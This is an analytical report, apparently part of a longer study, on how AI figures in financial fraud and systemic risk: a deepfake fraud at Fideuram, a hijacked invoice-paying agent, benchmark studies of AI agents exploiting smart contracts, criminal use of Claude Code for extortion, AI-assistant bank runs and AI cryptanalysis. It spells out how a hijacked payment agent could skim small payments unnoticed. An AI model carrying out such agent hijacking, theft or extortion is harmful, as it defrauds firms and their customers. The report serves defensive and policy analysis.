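Impersonation targets people who already have authority, so the thief doesn't have to break into anything. In February 2026 it cost Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, about €95 million. The bank and the authorities later recovered more than half.

La Verità's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram. Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* gives the fullest account of the fraud. On 23 February Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chair, received a WhatsApp message from an unfamiliar number. The sender claimed to be Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, and said a lawyer would call about buying a foreign bank. Supposedly, Fideuram had to handle the deal because Intesa could not buy the bank directly, and a leak might bring in the market regulator.

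Someone then phoned, using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer Molesini knew. Eleven documents followed, including a confidentiality agreement and a power of attorney that Messina appeared to have signed. On the same day, another impostor posing as Fideuram's chief executive told the head of treasury to expect urgent, confidential transfer requests from Molesini. Molesini then had the finance department send the money, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, according to Balmer's *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*. Balmer relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

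Accounts differ on how long the fraud took. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) says the transfers went out within a few hours, while La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February. If it lasted three days, Fideuram had much more opportunity to stop the later payments.

The bank's own security systems quickly raised the alarm, according to Adnkronos' *Truffa da 36 milioni di euro su WhatsApp*. A Chinese bank froze and returned €40 million, and investigators seized another €13 million in Portugal, together about 56% of the total. That should leave €42 million missing, but Balmer and Adnkronos report €36 million and La Verità reports €39.5 million. On any of these figures, the thieves got away with around 40% of the money they had ordered transferred, a far larger share than in the Bangladesh case. They had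 converted some of it into cryptocurrency.

A phone call to the real Messina or the real lawyer, on a number the bank already had, could have exposed the fraud. The head of treasury was probably best placed to make it, because a treasury handles payments every day and can make calling back a routine, while a chair may receive such a request once in a career. Even without a call, the bank should not have released any payment on Molesini's word alone, since he was a non-executive chair without operational powers. La Verità notes that it remains unclear which levels of approval the transfers went through.

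The thieves had prepared for such checks with the story about leaks, which gave everyone a reason not to ask around. A call-back rule is therefore reliable only if nobody can waive it for a senior person or an urgent deal.

The cloned voice seemed to confirm the request independently, but the documents and the second impostor also did much to make it believable. Thieves had used a similar method in 2018, with false e-mails and a bogus lawyer, to steal $18.6 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont. That money also went to China and Hong Kong. AI made an old type of fraud more convincing and may have reduced the skill it required.

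Video calls are no safer than voice calls. Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* reports that in 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with several faked executives. A familiar face or voice is therefore poor proof of identity on a call the other party started.

### A hijacked payment agent and a mistaken assistant

A payment agent also has authority to pay, so a thief who uses a false e-mail to hijack the invoice agent from the earlier example completes two stages at once without stealing a credential.

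The thief must then choose between taking a lot and staying unnoticed. A single payment of €10 million would empty the account but would be more than 160 times the company's largest routine payment. Emptying the account in payments of €60,000 would take 167 payments. One extra payment of €4,000 each working day would bring in about €84,000 a month and add only 2% to the company's spending.

A company that looks only for unusually large payments would miss a series of smaller fraudulent ones. It might notice sooner if the thief redirected a real supplier's money, because the supplier would complain. Letting the agent pay only accounts that a person has confirmed is more reliable, because it would stop even the first fraudulent payment. Without that control, the company has to recall the payment before the thief's money mules move the funds.

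A customer might give a personal AI assistant the login to a bank account and ask it to pay a builder €850. If the assistant misreads the bill and sends €8,500, the bank sees much the same thing as it would in a fraud, a properly formed order with valid credentials. But the builder has a name and an address and no plan to disappear, so the customer has a good chance of getting the money back. If the builder refuses to return it, the customer may be in a weaker position than a fraud victim, since there was no fraud to justify a recall.

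The customer may also struggle to hold the bank responsible. European Union law generally requires banks to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank could argue that the customer authorised the assistant, or that sharing the login was grossly negligent. American rules on consumer transfers do not treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Legislators and regulators wrote these rules with people in mind, and it is uncertain how the rules apply to AI assistants. Business customers often have less protection because their contracts with banks can remove some of it.

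The assistant's error affected only one bill, but its login may give it access to every account the customer has. An outsider who hijacked the assistant could use all of that access.

### Experiments on smart contracts

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The code alone controls who can withdraw money, so a thief who exploits one flaw can gain access, authorize a withdrawal and receive the money in a single step. Researchers can measure how much an AI agent could steal, in dollars, by letting it attack a copy of a blockchain.

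In an experiment Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave ten AI models 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each model had up to eight attempts per contract, with an hour for each attempt, and was given the contract's code and a copy of the blockchain. Together, the models exploited 207 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

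Because the models might have learned about some of these thefts from their training data, the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of 34, or 56%, for up to $4.6 million. The success rate held up on these newer contracts, but the dollar figure is less reliable because two flaws made up 92% of it. The rest came to about $370,000.

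The researchers then ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's run over all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a simulated profit of $218 before wages. An attacker independently exploited one of the flaws four days later and took about $1,000.

Running GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract and brought in about $1.30. Because the profit was only about 8 cents, small changes in cost would have a large effect on it. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 22% every two months. If costs fell at that rate for six months and revenue stayed the same, the cost per contract would drop to 58 cents and the profit would rise to 72 cents. Revenue would probably fall, however, as rival thieves and defenders ran the same searches, because only the first to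 reach a flaw can take the money.

Later studies disagree about how well agents perform on new targets. In EVMbench, a test that OpenAI released in February 2026 with two cryptocurrency firms, an agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) objected that the models might have seen many of those flaws in training, and tested five agents on 22 thefts that took place after all the models were released. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but no agent produced a working exploit for any of the thefts.

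*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, which were given the type and location of each flaw. A score of 100% meant taking at least as much as the real attacker in every case. GPT-5.5 scored highest on a set of 200 cases, with 43.7% at $2.39 per case.

| Study | Newer cases | What the agents received | Result on newer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended | Source code, account balances and large starting funds | 19 exploited by at least one of three models |
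| Peng and colleagues | 22 thefts after the models' release | A copy of the blockchain, but no hints | No working exploits |
| Huang and colleagues | Thefts from 2025 onwards | The type and location of the flaw | Opus 4.7 scored 38.8%, compared with 44.9% on older cases |

Differences in how much help the agents received probably explain much of the disagreement. Peng's agents had to collect information from the blockchain and prepare the tokens for the attack themselves, while Xiao's began with a million units of the blockchain's currency. Peng's sample was also small and the models date from February 2026 or earlier, so the agents' complete failure in that study is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

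*EvoPoC* (2026) suggests that people who find a flaw may have a stronger financial incentive to exploit it than to report it. The paper describes an AI system that reproduced 85 past thefts worth $116.2 million. The system also found 21 previously unknown flaws, 16 of which the developers acknowledged or fixed. These findings helped protect $70.6 million but earned the researchers only $2,900 in rewards.

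Faulty contracts often cannot be repaired. Of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues collected, 388 had no mechanism for replacing the faulty code. On contracts that could be repaired, GPT-5.5 produced a working fix in only 23.4% of cases. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) adds that owners may be pseudonymous and offer no way to report a problem. Xiao and colleagues got no answer from one of two developers and found no way to contact the other.

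### Why irreversible payments pay better

A thief's expected profit from one attempt is roughly p × A × k − c, where p is the chance that the payment goes through, A is the amount, k is the share the thief keeps after recoveries and accomplices' cuts, and c is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose a thief steals €1 million by bank transfer. If banks recover 56%, as they did for Fideuram, and accomplices take half of the rest, as in Syracuse, the thief keeps €220,000, so k is 0.22. If the thief steals the same amount in cryptocurrency, nobody can reverse the transfer, and laundering costs an assumed 10%, the thief keeps €900,000, so k is 0.9. The cryptocurrency thief could earn the same as the bank thief while succeeding only about a quarter as often.

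AI mainly reduces c, which makes smaller victims worth attacking. With a 1% chance of success and a k of 0.22, an attempt that costs €10,000 in skilled labour pays only if the target can yield more than about €4.5 million. If an agent can make the same attempt for €10, that threshold falls to about €4,500. Many small companies have been safe partly because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time, and they may lose that protection.

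Cryptocurrency's public ledger helps investigators trace stolen funds, and exchanges can sometimes freeze them. But the victim has no right to recall the payment, so nearly all of the protection has to come beforehand. Instant bank transfers also make ordinary companies rely more on controls before payment, because money mules can start moving the stolen money sooner.

### Data extortion

In data extortion, criminals steal confidential files and threaten to publish them unless the victim pays. Because the victim authorises the payment, often in cryptocurrency, the criminals don't need to hijack a payment system or deceive a clerk.

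In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped to break into networks, collect credentials and choose which data to steal. It then analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000, and drafted the ransom notes.

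Anthropic could see what its own agent had done, so its account is good evidence that one person used AI to do work that might once have taken a team. It is much weaker evidence of the damage, because the amount demanded may not be the amount paid.

A more recent case suggests that stealing data can cost little. In September 2026, according to Forbes Italia, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack up to 100 organisations and stole the details of hundreds of thousands of payment cards in five days. The agents ran on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and an older version of Claude. The operation cost about $8,000, or about $80 per target if there were 100. Forbes Italia mentions no ransom demand, and the hacker would still have had to sell the card details or use them before banks cancelled the cards.

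Payment limits do nothing against data extortion. Unlike a stolen card, which a bank can cancel, a customer's private records can't be recalled once a criminal has copied them. A firm can reduce how much a criminal can steal by applying least privilege to its files, so that each user or AI agent can open only the ones it needs. It can also reduce the pressure to pay by deciding in advance how it would inform customers.

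### How much of the loss involves AI

Official figures support the view that most losses come from ordinary fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded nearly $21 billion in reported losses for 2025, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about $893 million of that, or 4%.

The 4% share could be too low, because many victims, like many security chiefs, can't tell whether AI was involved. But some of the frauds in the AI category would have succeeded without AI, so the losses it caused may be smaller than the share implies. Biometric Update repeats a projection by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could drive American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, nearly twice the FBI's total for every kind of internet crime in 2025.

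Unchained (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid verified 212 cryptocurrency thefts in the first half of 2026, about 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025. Losses totalled about $1.1 billion, and the four largest thefts accounted for 64% of that. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that losses from attacks on decentralised finance, the services built on smart contracts, were 74% below their 2022 peak. Blockaid described a $216,000 exploit of Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, as the first AI-related exploit.

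One would expect more attacks with smaller losses if AI had made attacks easier to attempt, but better detection could also raise the number recorded. Natalie Newson of CertiK, another security firm, says in an article on LCX that proving an attacker used AI to find a flaw can be difficult. She looks for indirect signs instead, and has seen a large increase in attacks on older contracts. Old contracts are a natural target for an agent that can search thousands of them with little effort, although a patient human could attack them too.

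The sceptic is therefore probably right that most losses today come from fraud that doesn't use AI. That is a good reason to spend first on measures that stop both kinds of fraud, such as calling back on a known number and confirming new accounts. But a particular firm can't assume it is safe. Fideuram's loss came from a single deception, and a firm has to be able to survive its worst case even if AI accounts for only a small share of fraud nationally.

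## Disruption of payments, banks and markets

Unlike a theft, which mainly hurts the firm that loses the money, a disruption can spread to banks that were not attacked, because banks rely on one another's payments and often on the same suppliers. Most of the evidence on how disruptions spread comes from accidents, attacks by people and simulations. AI agents could make such events more likely or faster, but that is still largely conjecture.

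| Scenario | Trigger | How it spreads | Existing brake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a critical third party | An attack or a bad update | All clients lose the service at once | Disconnection, a second supplier, manual work | Real outages |
| Halt in a large bank's payments | An attack on the bank's systems | Other banks miss money they were expecting | Central bank lending | Simulation with real payment data |
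| Corrupted records | An intruder or faulty software changes balances | Banks stop paying until they know what is true | Reconciliation, a bank holiday | An accident, economic analysis |
| Deposit flight | A rumour or a better interest rate | Many customers' assistants move money together | Deposit insurance, central bank lending | Bank runs without AI |
| False news or poisoned data | A hacked account or altered data source | Trading programs react, and others follow the price | Corrections, trading halts | Brief market falls |
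| Trading agents that react alike | A shared signal or model | Sales lower the price, which causes more sales | Trading halts, limits on borrowing | Past crashes |

### A flaw in a shared supplier

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, including machines at banks. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers had to repair many of the computers by hand.

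An attack can have a similar effect. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, describes an apparent ransomware attack that year on Finastra, which supplies payment services to banks. Finastra responded by disconnecting its servers, which left some customers without access to payments. Disconnection is often the fastest way to contain an attack, but it causes its own outage. A bank can tolerate that only if it has another supplier or can work by hand for a while.

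Shared suppliers also make an attack cheaper per victim. If a criminal spends €200,000 finding and exploiting a flaw at a supplier that serves 100 banks, the attack costs €2,000 per bank. A model that finds flaws more cheaply would lower that cost further.

Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' lists of each supplier's clients to estimate the damage. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves, the money it holds at the central bank and uses to pay other banks, fell well below their usual level. On average, the failure of a supplier with several large and medium-sized clients would impair banks holding 60% of bank assets.

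The Bank of England says that payments through the systems it supervises exceed £400 billion a day, and that settled securities trades exceed £1 trillion. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". A firm's contingency plan would be of little use in that case if it assumed that competitors were still operating.

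### A halt in one large bank's payments

The main scenario in the New York study is an attack on a single bank. The study's data come from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Banks sent about $2.8 trillion through Fedwire on an average day in 2018, and the five most active banks accounted for nearly half of that.

For each day of 2018, Eisenbach and colleagues took the payments that banks actually made and deleted those sent by one of the top five. They kept the payments to that bank, because Fedwire can credit a bank's account even when the bank's computers are down. The attacked bank therefore kept receiving money that other banks needed and sent none out. The economists then recalculated every other bank's end-of-day reserves.

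Suppose a hypothetical bank starts the day with $10 billion in reserves, expects to receive $6 billion from the attacked bank and $4 billion from others, and pays out $10 billion. Normally it would end the day with $10 billion. If the attacked bank sends nothing, the hypothetical bank ends with $4 billion and would probably count as impaired in the study.

On average, 6% of the other banks became impaired, but they included some of the largest and held about 38% of the assets. The journal version of the study, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), lowers the estimate to 31% of the network, so "about a third" is a fair summary. An impaired bank is short of cash at the end of one day and may be able to borrow it, so neither figure means that a third of the banking system would fail.

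Some of the model's assumptions raise its estimate of the damage and others lower it. It assumes that the other banks keep paying as usual and that the Federal Reserve doesn't step in, whereas prompt lending would reduce the damage. But it also covers only one day and leaves out about half of Fedwire's participants, which together make about a quarter of the payments.

The economists relaxed some of these assumptions:

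- If the attack continued, the average cash shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth, or about 20% of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time.
- If other banks protected themselves by holding back payments, the number of impaired banks hardly changed. But the payments they withheld were worth nearly a full day of American economic output on average, and more than 2.5 days' output in the worst cases.
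- If the attacker knew the worst date to strike a particular large bank, the damage was 38% greater than with no such knowledge.
- Attacks on groups of small banks could also do harm. On 9% of days, some group of American banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could impair at least one of the largest institutions. Adding the small branches of foreign banks raised that to 72% of days.

The study's spillover estimates apply whatever stops the payments, though the study isn't about AI. AI could affect how likely such an attack is and which date the attacker chooses. An agent inside a bank's network might work out the bank's busiest payment days from its internal records, though this is conjecture. The finding about small banks matters more for defence, because it means supervisors can't protect the system by securing only the largest banks.

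### Corrupted records

An intruder who changes account balances may do more lasting harm than one who shuts a bank down. If someone alters 5,000 of a bank's 5 million account balances, the bank has to check all 5 million because it doesn't know which are wrong. If the changes began a month ago, backups made since then contain wrong balances too.

Eisenbach and colleagues think a bank would be unlikely to keep paying from records it knew were corrupt, because Fedwire payments are final. It would more likely stop and rebuild its data by comparing them with other banks' records. Corrupted records would then halt payments, as before, but probably for longer, so the five-day estimate becomes more relevant than the one-day estimate. If the missing payments led to legal disputes, the losses could reach 37% of core capital at the worst-hit 5% of affected banks.

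Such problems can last for weeks even when nobody is trying to hide the errors, as happened at the Royal Bank of Scotland group in June 2012. A failed software upgrade disrupted banking for more than 6.5 million customers, and many couldn't get an accurate balance.

A hijacked agent with permission to edit accounts could cause the same trouble using valid credentials, and so could an agent that exceeds its authority. The main safeguard is a separate record that the agent can't change. Authorities could also declare a bank holiday, which closes banks to give them time to repair their data. This would be very disruptive, because customers couldn't use their money either.

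### Deposit flight

A bank run can start without anyone breaking into the bank's systems. Suppose a bank holds €50 billion in household deposits, of which €10 billion belongs to customers whose AI assistants are allowed to move money. If a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble and half of that €10 billion leaves in a day, the bank loses €5 billion, or 10% of its household deposits.

International liquidity rules require a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. The standard assumption is that 5% of stable, insured household deposits leave in that time, and at least 10% of less stable ones. If 70% of the invented bank's deposits are stable, it has to plan for €3.25 billion of withdrawals over the month. The assistants would withdraw €5 billion on the first day. Assumed outflows are faster for company deposits, so a bank with more business customers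 would have a larger buffer.

Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits even faster. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023, roughly a quarter of the total, using phones, online banking and group chats. The bank expected another $100 billion to leave the next day, when regulators closed it. To match the withdrawals of 9 March, AI assistants at the invented bank would have to control about half of all deposits and move half of what they controlled.

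A bank run at machine speed therefore doesn't require AI. But Silicon Valley Bank had unusual customers, mostly technology companies and their investors, who knew one another and held far more than deposit insurance covered. Ordinary savers are slower, partly because moving money takes effort. A saver with €20,000 might ignore a rate half a percentage point higher elsewhere, since it is worth only €100 a year. An AI assistant can move the money without any effort from the saver. Deposits that bankers and regulators regard as stable could therefore become less stable, even without a rumour about the bank.

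The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in a November report that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent worked as intended. The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority.

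A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October supports the description "limited". Of the responding firms, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. But the survey covers financial firms' own agents, not the customers' assistants that a run would come from.

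Some banks already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. A limit on transfers by assistants would slow a run. If the €10 billion sits in 500,000 accounts and half of the assistants try to withdraw the full balance, a limit of €2,000 a day would cut the first day's outflow from €5 billion to €500 million. The limit only works if the bank can recognise which transfers come from assistants. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The limit also wouldn't stop frightened customers from logging in and moving their money themselves.

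Eisenbach and colleagues point out that if a cyberattack blocks withdrawals, customers gain nothing by being first in the queue, which weakens the incentive to run. Customers may instead withdraw money from banks that are still working, because they don't know which one will be hit next.

### False news and poisoned data

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, caused a smaller dip.

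A criminal who had bet €50 million on a fall could have made about €500,000 from a 1% drop, but only by closing the bet within minutes, and the broker would have a record of it. Both stories were easy to refute, because anyone nearby could see that the buildings were intact. A cloned voice of a bank's chair admitting to hidden losses would take longer to disprove, and it would be more dangerous because it could cause a run on deposits as well as a fall in the share price.

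An attacker can mislead a trading model directly by poisoning its data, which means altering the information it learns from or uses to decide what to buy or sell. Changing a share price usually requires trading, which costs money, but flooding social media with false opinions costs very little, so a model that trades on online sentiment is an easier target. Firms can compare several independent sources and cap the size of any trade that depends on only one.

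The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made the most alarming claims about such attacks in a June 2026 article. The article describes "AI-enabled financial operations", in which states use AI to destabilise flows of money, support ransomware gangs and poison financial models. It asserts that in March 2025 several Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading that suggested an adversary had subtly altered their data.

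The article calls the details confidential and doesn't identify the institutions, the markets or the size of the trades, so readers can't check the claim. Unusual trading also has more ordinary explanations, such as a software error or a faulty data feed. Markets were volatile that month as investors reacted to American tariff announcements, and models trained on calmer periods may have behaved oddly. The article offers no independent support for the claim, such as data logs showing what someone changed or an account from a regulator or an exchange, so the episode remains conjecture.

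Other parts of the article have better support. Blockchain analysts attribute more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 to North Korea, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. These thefts are good evidence that a government steals on a huge scale, but weak evidence that governments use AI to destabilise markets, because theft has a different aim from disruption and depends on working markets where the stolen assets can be sold.

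The Atlantic Council also imagines a ransomware attack on regional banks, timed to coincide with bets against their shares. Attackers would move the ransoms through cryptocurrency exchanges and exploit the resulting jumps in trading to cause more instability. Timing an attack to match such bets is plausible, since an attacker who knows about an outage in advance could profit from the fall in the share price. It is much less plausible that moving the ransoms would cause such jumps in trading, because a ransom of $50 million would be tiny beside the billions of dollars of cryptocurrency that people trade every day.

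As a defence, the article proposes AI agents with "nurtured consciousness", meaning that allied values and rules limit and guide their autonomy. It would be hard to test for this quality, and much easier for a firm to test whether its systems reject a suspicious data source or block an oversized trade.

### Trading agents that react alike

Trading agents could cause a crash without an attacker or false information. Suppose 100 funds each decide whether to buy or sell €10 million of the same bond. If they decide independently, most of the orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about €100 million. If they all use the same model and all sell as a result, the imbalance is €1 billion. The imbalance grows with the square root of the number of funds when their decisions are independent, but with the number itself when their decisions are identical. With 10,000 funds, identical decisions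 would therefore produce an imbalance 100 times as large as independent ones.

The first sales also lower the price, which can lead other agents to sell. Funds that have borrowed to invest may have to sell, because their lenders demand repayment as their holdings lose value.

Similar trading strategies have caused trouble before. In August 2007 several American funds with similar computer models lost heavily within days as they sold the same shares. The Bank of England reported in November 2026 that many hedge funds follow similar strategies in government bond markets, and that sales by such funds contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The effects on other markets, including the market for British government bonds, were limited.

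It is uncertain whether AI agents would make this worse. Many firms use models from the same few companies, so their agents are more likely to react in similar ways. But firms also give their agents different goals, data and risk limits, and an agent that predicts panic selling by the others might profit by buying.

The Bank of England is using simulations to study the risks AI poses to the financial system. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank planned to focus on herding and rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that its approach to AI was "wait-and-see". In Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets. The most useful comparison would be between markets where all agents run on the same model and markets where they run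 on several. If sales were equally synchronised in both, using a wider range of models would do little to reduce herding.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

All these systems depend on cryptography, which keeps financial messages secret and proves who sent them. A criminal who broke it could read confidential records or forge payment orders. Two developments threaten it, and public discussion in late 2026 often confused them.

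The older threat is quantum computing. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect much of the internet, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a large enough quantum computer could solve them, but no one has built one yet. To prepare, banks are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems that should be hard for both kinds of computer.

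The newer threat is that AI models could find better mathematical methods. A new method might work on computers attackers already have, so they would not have to wait for a quantum computer. It might also weaken the post-quantum replacements.

Anthropic's result of 30 November 2026 is of the second kind, but the attack still needs a quantum computer. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack lattice-based cryptography. This family of methods underlies two leading post-quantum standards, ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which provides digital signatures.

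*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the outside cryptographers of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, explains why the standards are still safe. The new method changes how quickly the work needed to solve the problem grows with one of its dimensions, n. Cryptographers had expected exponential growth. In a simplified example where the work is 2 to the power n/2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶. Under the new method, the work for a fixed number of components grows more like n to the power log n. Leaving out the constants, the same doubling raises it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

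But the constants are enormous. Breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (a 302-digit number), vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so the improvement doesn't apply directly to their stronger versions. The group still expects the attack to improve soon, and says the key question is whether the improvements will reduce the work needed to break real systems.

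Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers. But the review group mentions separate work, based on a mathematical result from OpenAI, that makes such attacks on structured lattices slightly faster.

| Claim | What has been shown publicly | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers will break RSA | The mathematics, but no large enough machine | None yet, though data stolen now may become readable |
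| AI weakened a proposed signature scheme, HAWK, and a reduced version of the AES cipher | Better attacks, which Anthropic published in July 2026 | None |
| AI weakened lattice-based cryptography | A theoretical quantum attack | None at present |
| AI companies found weaknesses in present-day encryption | Only official statements | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies |
| AI cracked RSA-2048 | Nothing | None, as the rumour appears unfounded |

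The official statements are the hardest to assess. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems after AI companies privately disclosed new weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official as saying that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic published. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that on the same day the NSA and two other US bodies said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the weakness is serious but narrow, or if exploiting it is still impractical, but outsiders can't tell which is the case.

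British regulators have been just as worried. Seers reports in *UK watchdog urges banks to prepare for AI-driven cryptography risks* that Katharine Braddick, who heads the Prudential Regulation Authority, told Parliament that decryption now seemed to be "a risk arising from frontier AI". The published results don't show that AI can decrypt anything banks use, although she may have known about the private disclosures. The chief executive of Lloyds Bank said the bank had seen no immediate security concerns.

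Banks have reason to upgrade whoever is right, because spies can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. If a bank doesn't upgrade a system until 2031 and its records must stay secret for ten years, the old encryption has to last until 2041. British guidance told organisations to have a plan by 2028, upgrade essential systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The Bank of England's November report called upgrading an "immediate financial stability priority". CNA's *Bank of England urged lenders to upgrade quantum security* reports that on 2 December the Bank told lenders to move faster.

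The lattice result is no reason to delay replacing today's systems, because a quantum computer could break them with far less work than the new attack needs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends using the strongest version of the standards that an application can support and combining methods that rely on different mathematics. It also advises designing systems so that staff can quickly replace a broken method. A bank that can do this is better prepared for an unexpected mathematical discovery than one that only installs the newest standard.

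### Which brakes work at machine speed

The financial system has survived crashes, runs and outages before, and its safeguards largely work regardless of the cause. However, some of them act much more slowly than an AI agent can.

| Brake | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Automatic, within seconds | Covers only venues that have one |
| Central bank lending | Automatic during the day if the bank has already pledged assets, otherwise hours or days | Supplies cash but can't repair systems |
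| Deposit insurance | Reassures savers in advance, but payouts take days | Doesn't cover large balances |
| Manual fallback | Hours or days | Handles only a fraction of normal payments |

Automatic trading halts have worked quickly enough to interrupt automated selling. On 6 May 2010 American share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes, after an automated program sold a large number of futures contracts. An exchange's software paused trading in those futures for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. American exchanges now also halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. But an agent that can't sell shares may sell other assets instead. Many bonds and currencies trade directly between firms, with no central exchange to call a halt, and cryptocurrency trades around the clock.

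Central bank lending works well when payments halt, because it replaces the missing cash. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion on 12 September 2001, after the attacks in New York had damaged banks' communications. How quickly a bank can borrow depends on preparation. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, couldn't move enough of its assets to the Federal Reserve in time to borrow against them. Eisenbach and colleagues add that lending may be less effective after a cyberattack, since a bank that can't send payments can't pass on borrowed money. They suggest that authorities could temporarily suspend liquidity requirements and publicly confirm which banks were unaffected.

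Deposit insurance is meant to stop bank runs before they start. In the European Union it generally covers €100,000 per person at each bank, so most savers have little reason to rush to withdraw their money. An AI assistant may move the money anyway if its owner has told it to find the best rate or to avoid any delay in access, since EU payouts can take up to seven working days, a long wait for someone with rent to pay. Insurance would therefore slow a run by AI assistants only if their developers made them take it into account.

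Manual fallback is the weakest of the four. *Major central banks 'concerned' cyber attacks will shut down the world's payment systems* (seemorerocks, 2026), a blog repost of a Reuters story, describes a survey of 25 central banks by OMFIF, a think tank, and Giesecke+Devrient, a security technology company. More than 70% said a 24-hour failure of key payment systems would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability, and only 8% said offline payments would be widely available. Giesecke+Devrient has an interest in this conclusion because it sells banknotes and technology for offline payments, but central banks are likely to know whether their countries have a fallback.

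Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying that relying on human approval for everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic". People can instead set limits in advance and let machines enforce them, as exchanges do with trading halts. These limits are especially important for deposits, because instant euro transfers run around the clock. AI assistants could start a bank run on a Saturday evening, long before the bank's treasury staff and its supervisors were back at work.

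## Espionage, infiltration and covert influence

Spies, false employees and propagandists need to go unnoticed by their victims, sometimes for years, and they spend much of their effort on staying hidden. Thefts and outages, by contrast, are eventually noticed because money is missing or a service has stopped. AI agents make staying hidden easier in several ways, but they also create new ways to get caught.

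### What agents make cheaper and what they give away

Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* provides the most detailed public evidence, drawn from misuse of the company's Claude models. AI most obviously reduces the number of staff an operation needs. A Chinese intelligence unit that watched religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, but by 2026 a single office with an AI assistant was producing thousands of investigations a month.

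Agents also let operators work in languages they don't speak. Another Chinese operator, who knew no Arabic, spent several days trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and commented on whether the deception was convincing.

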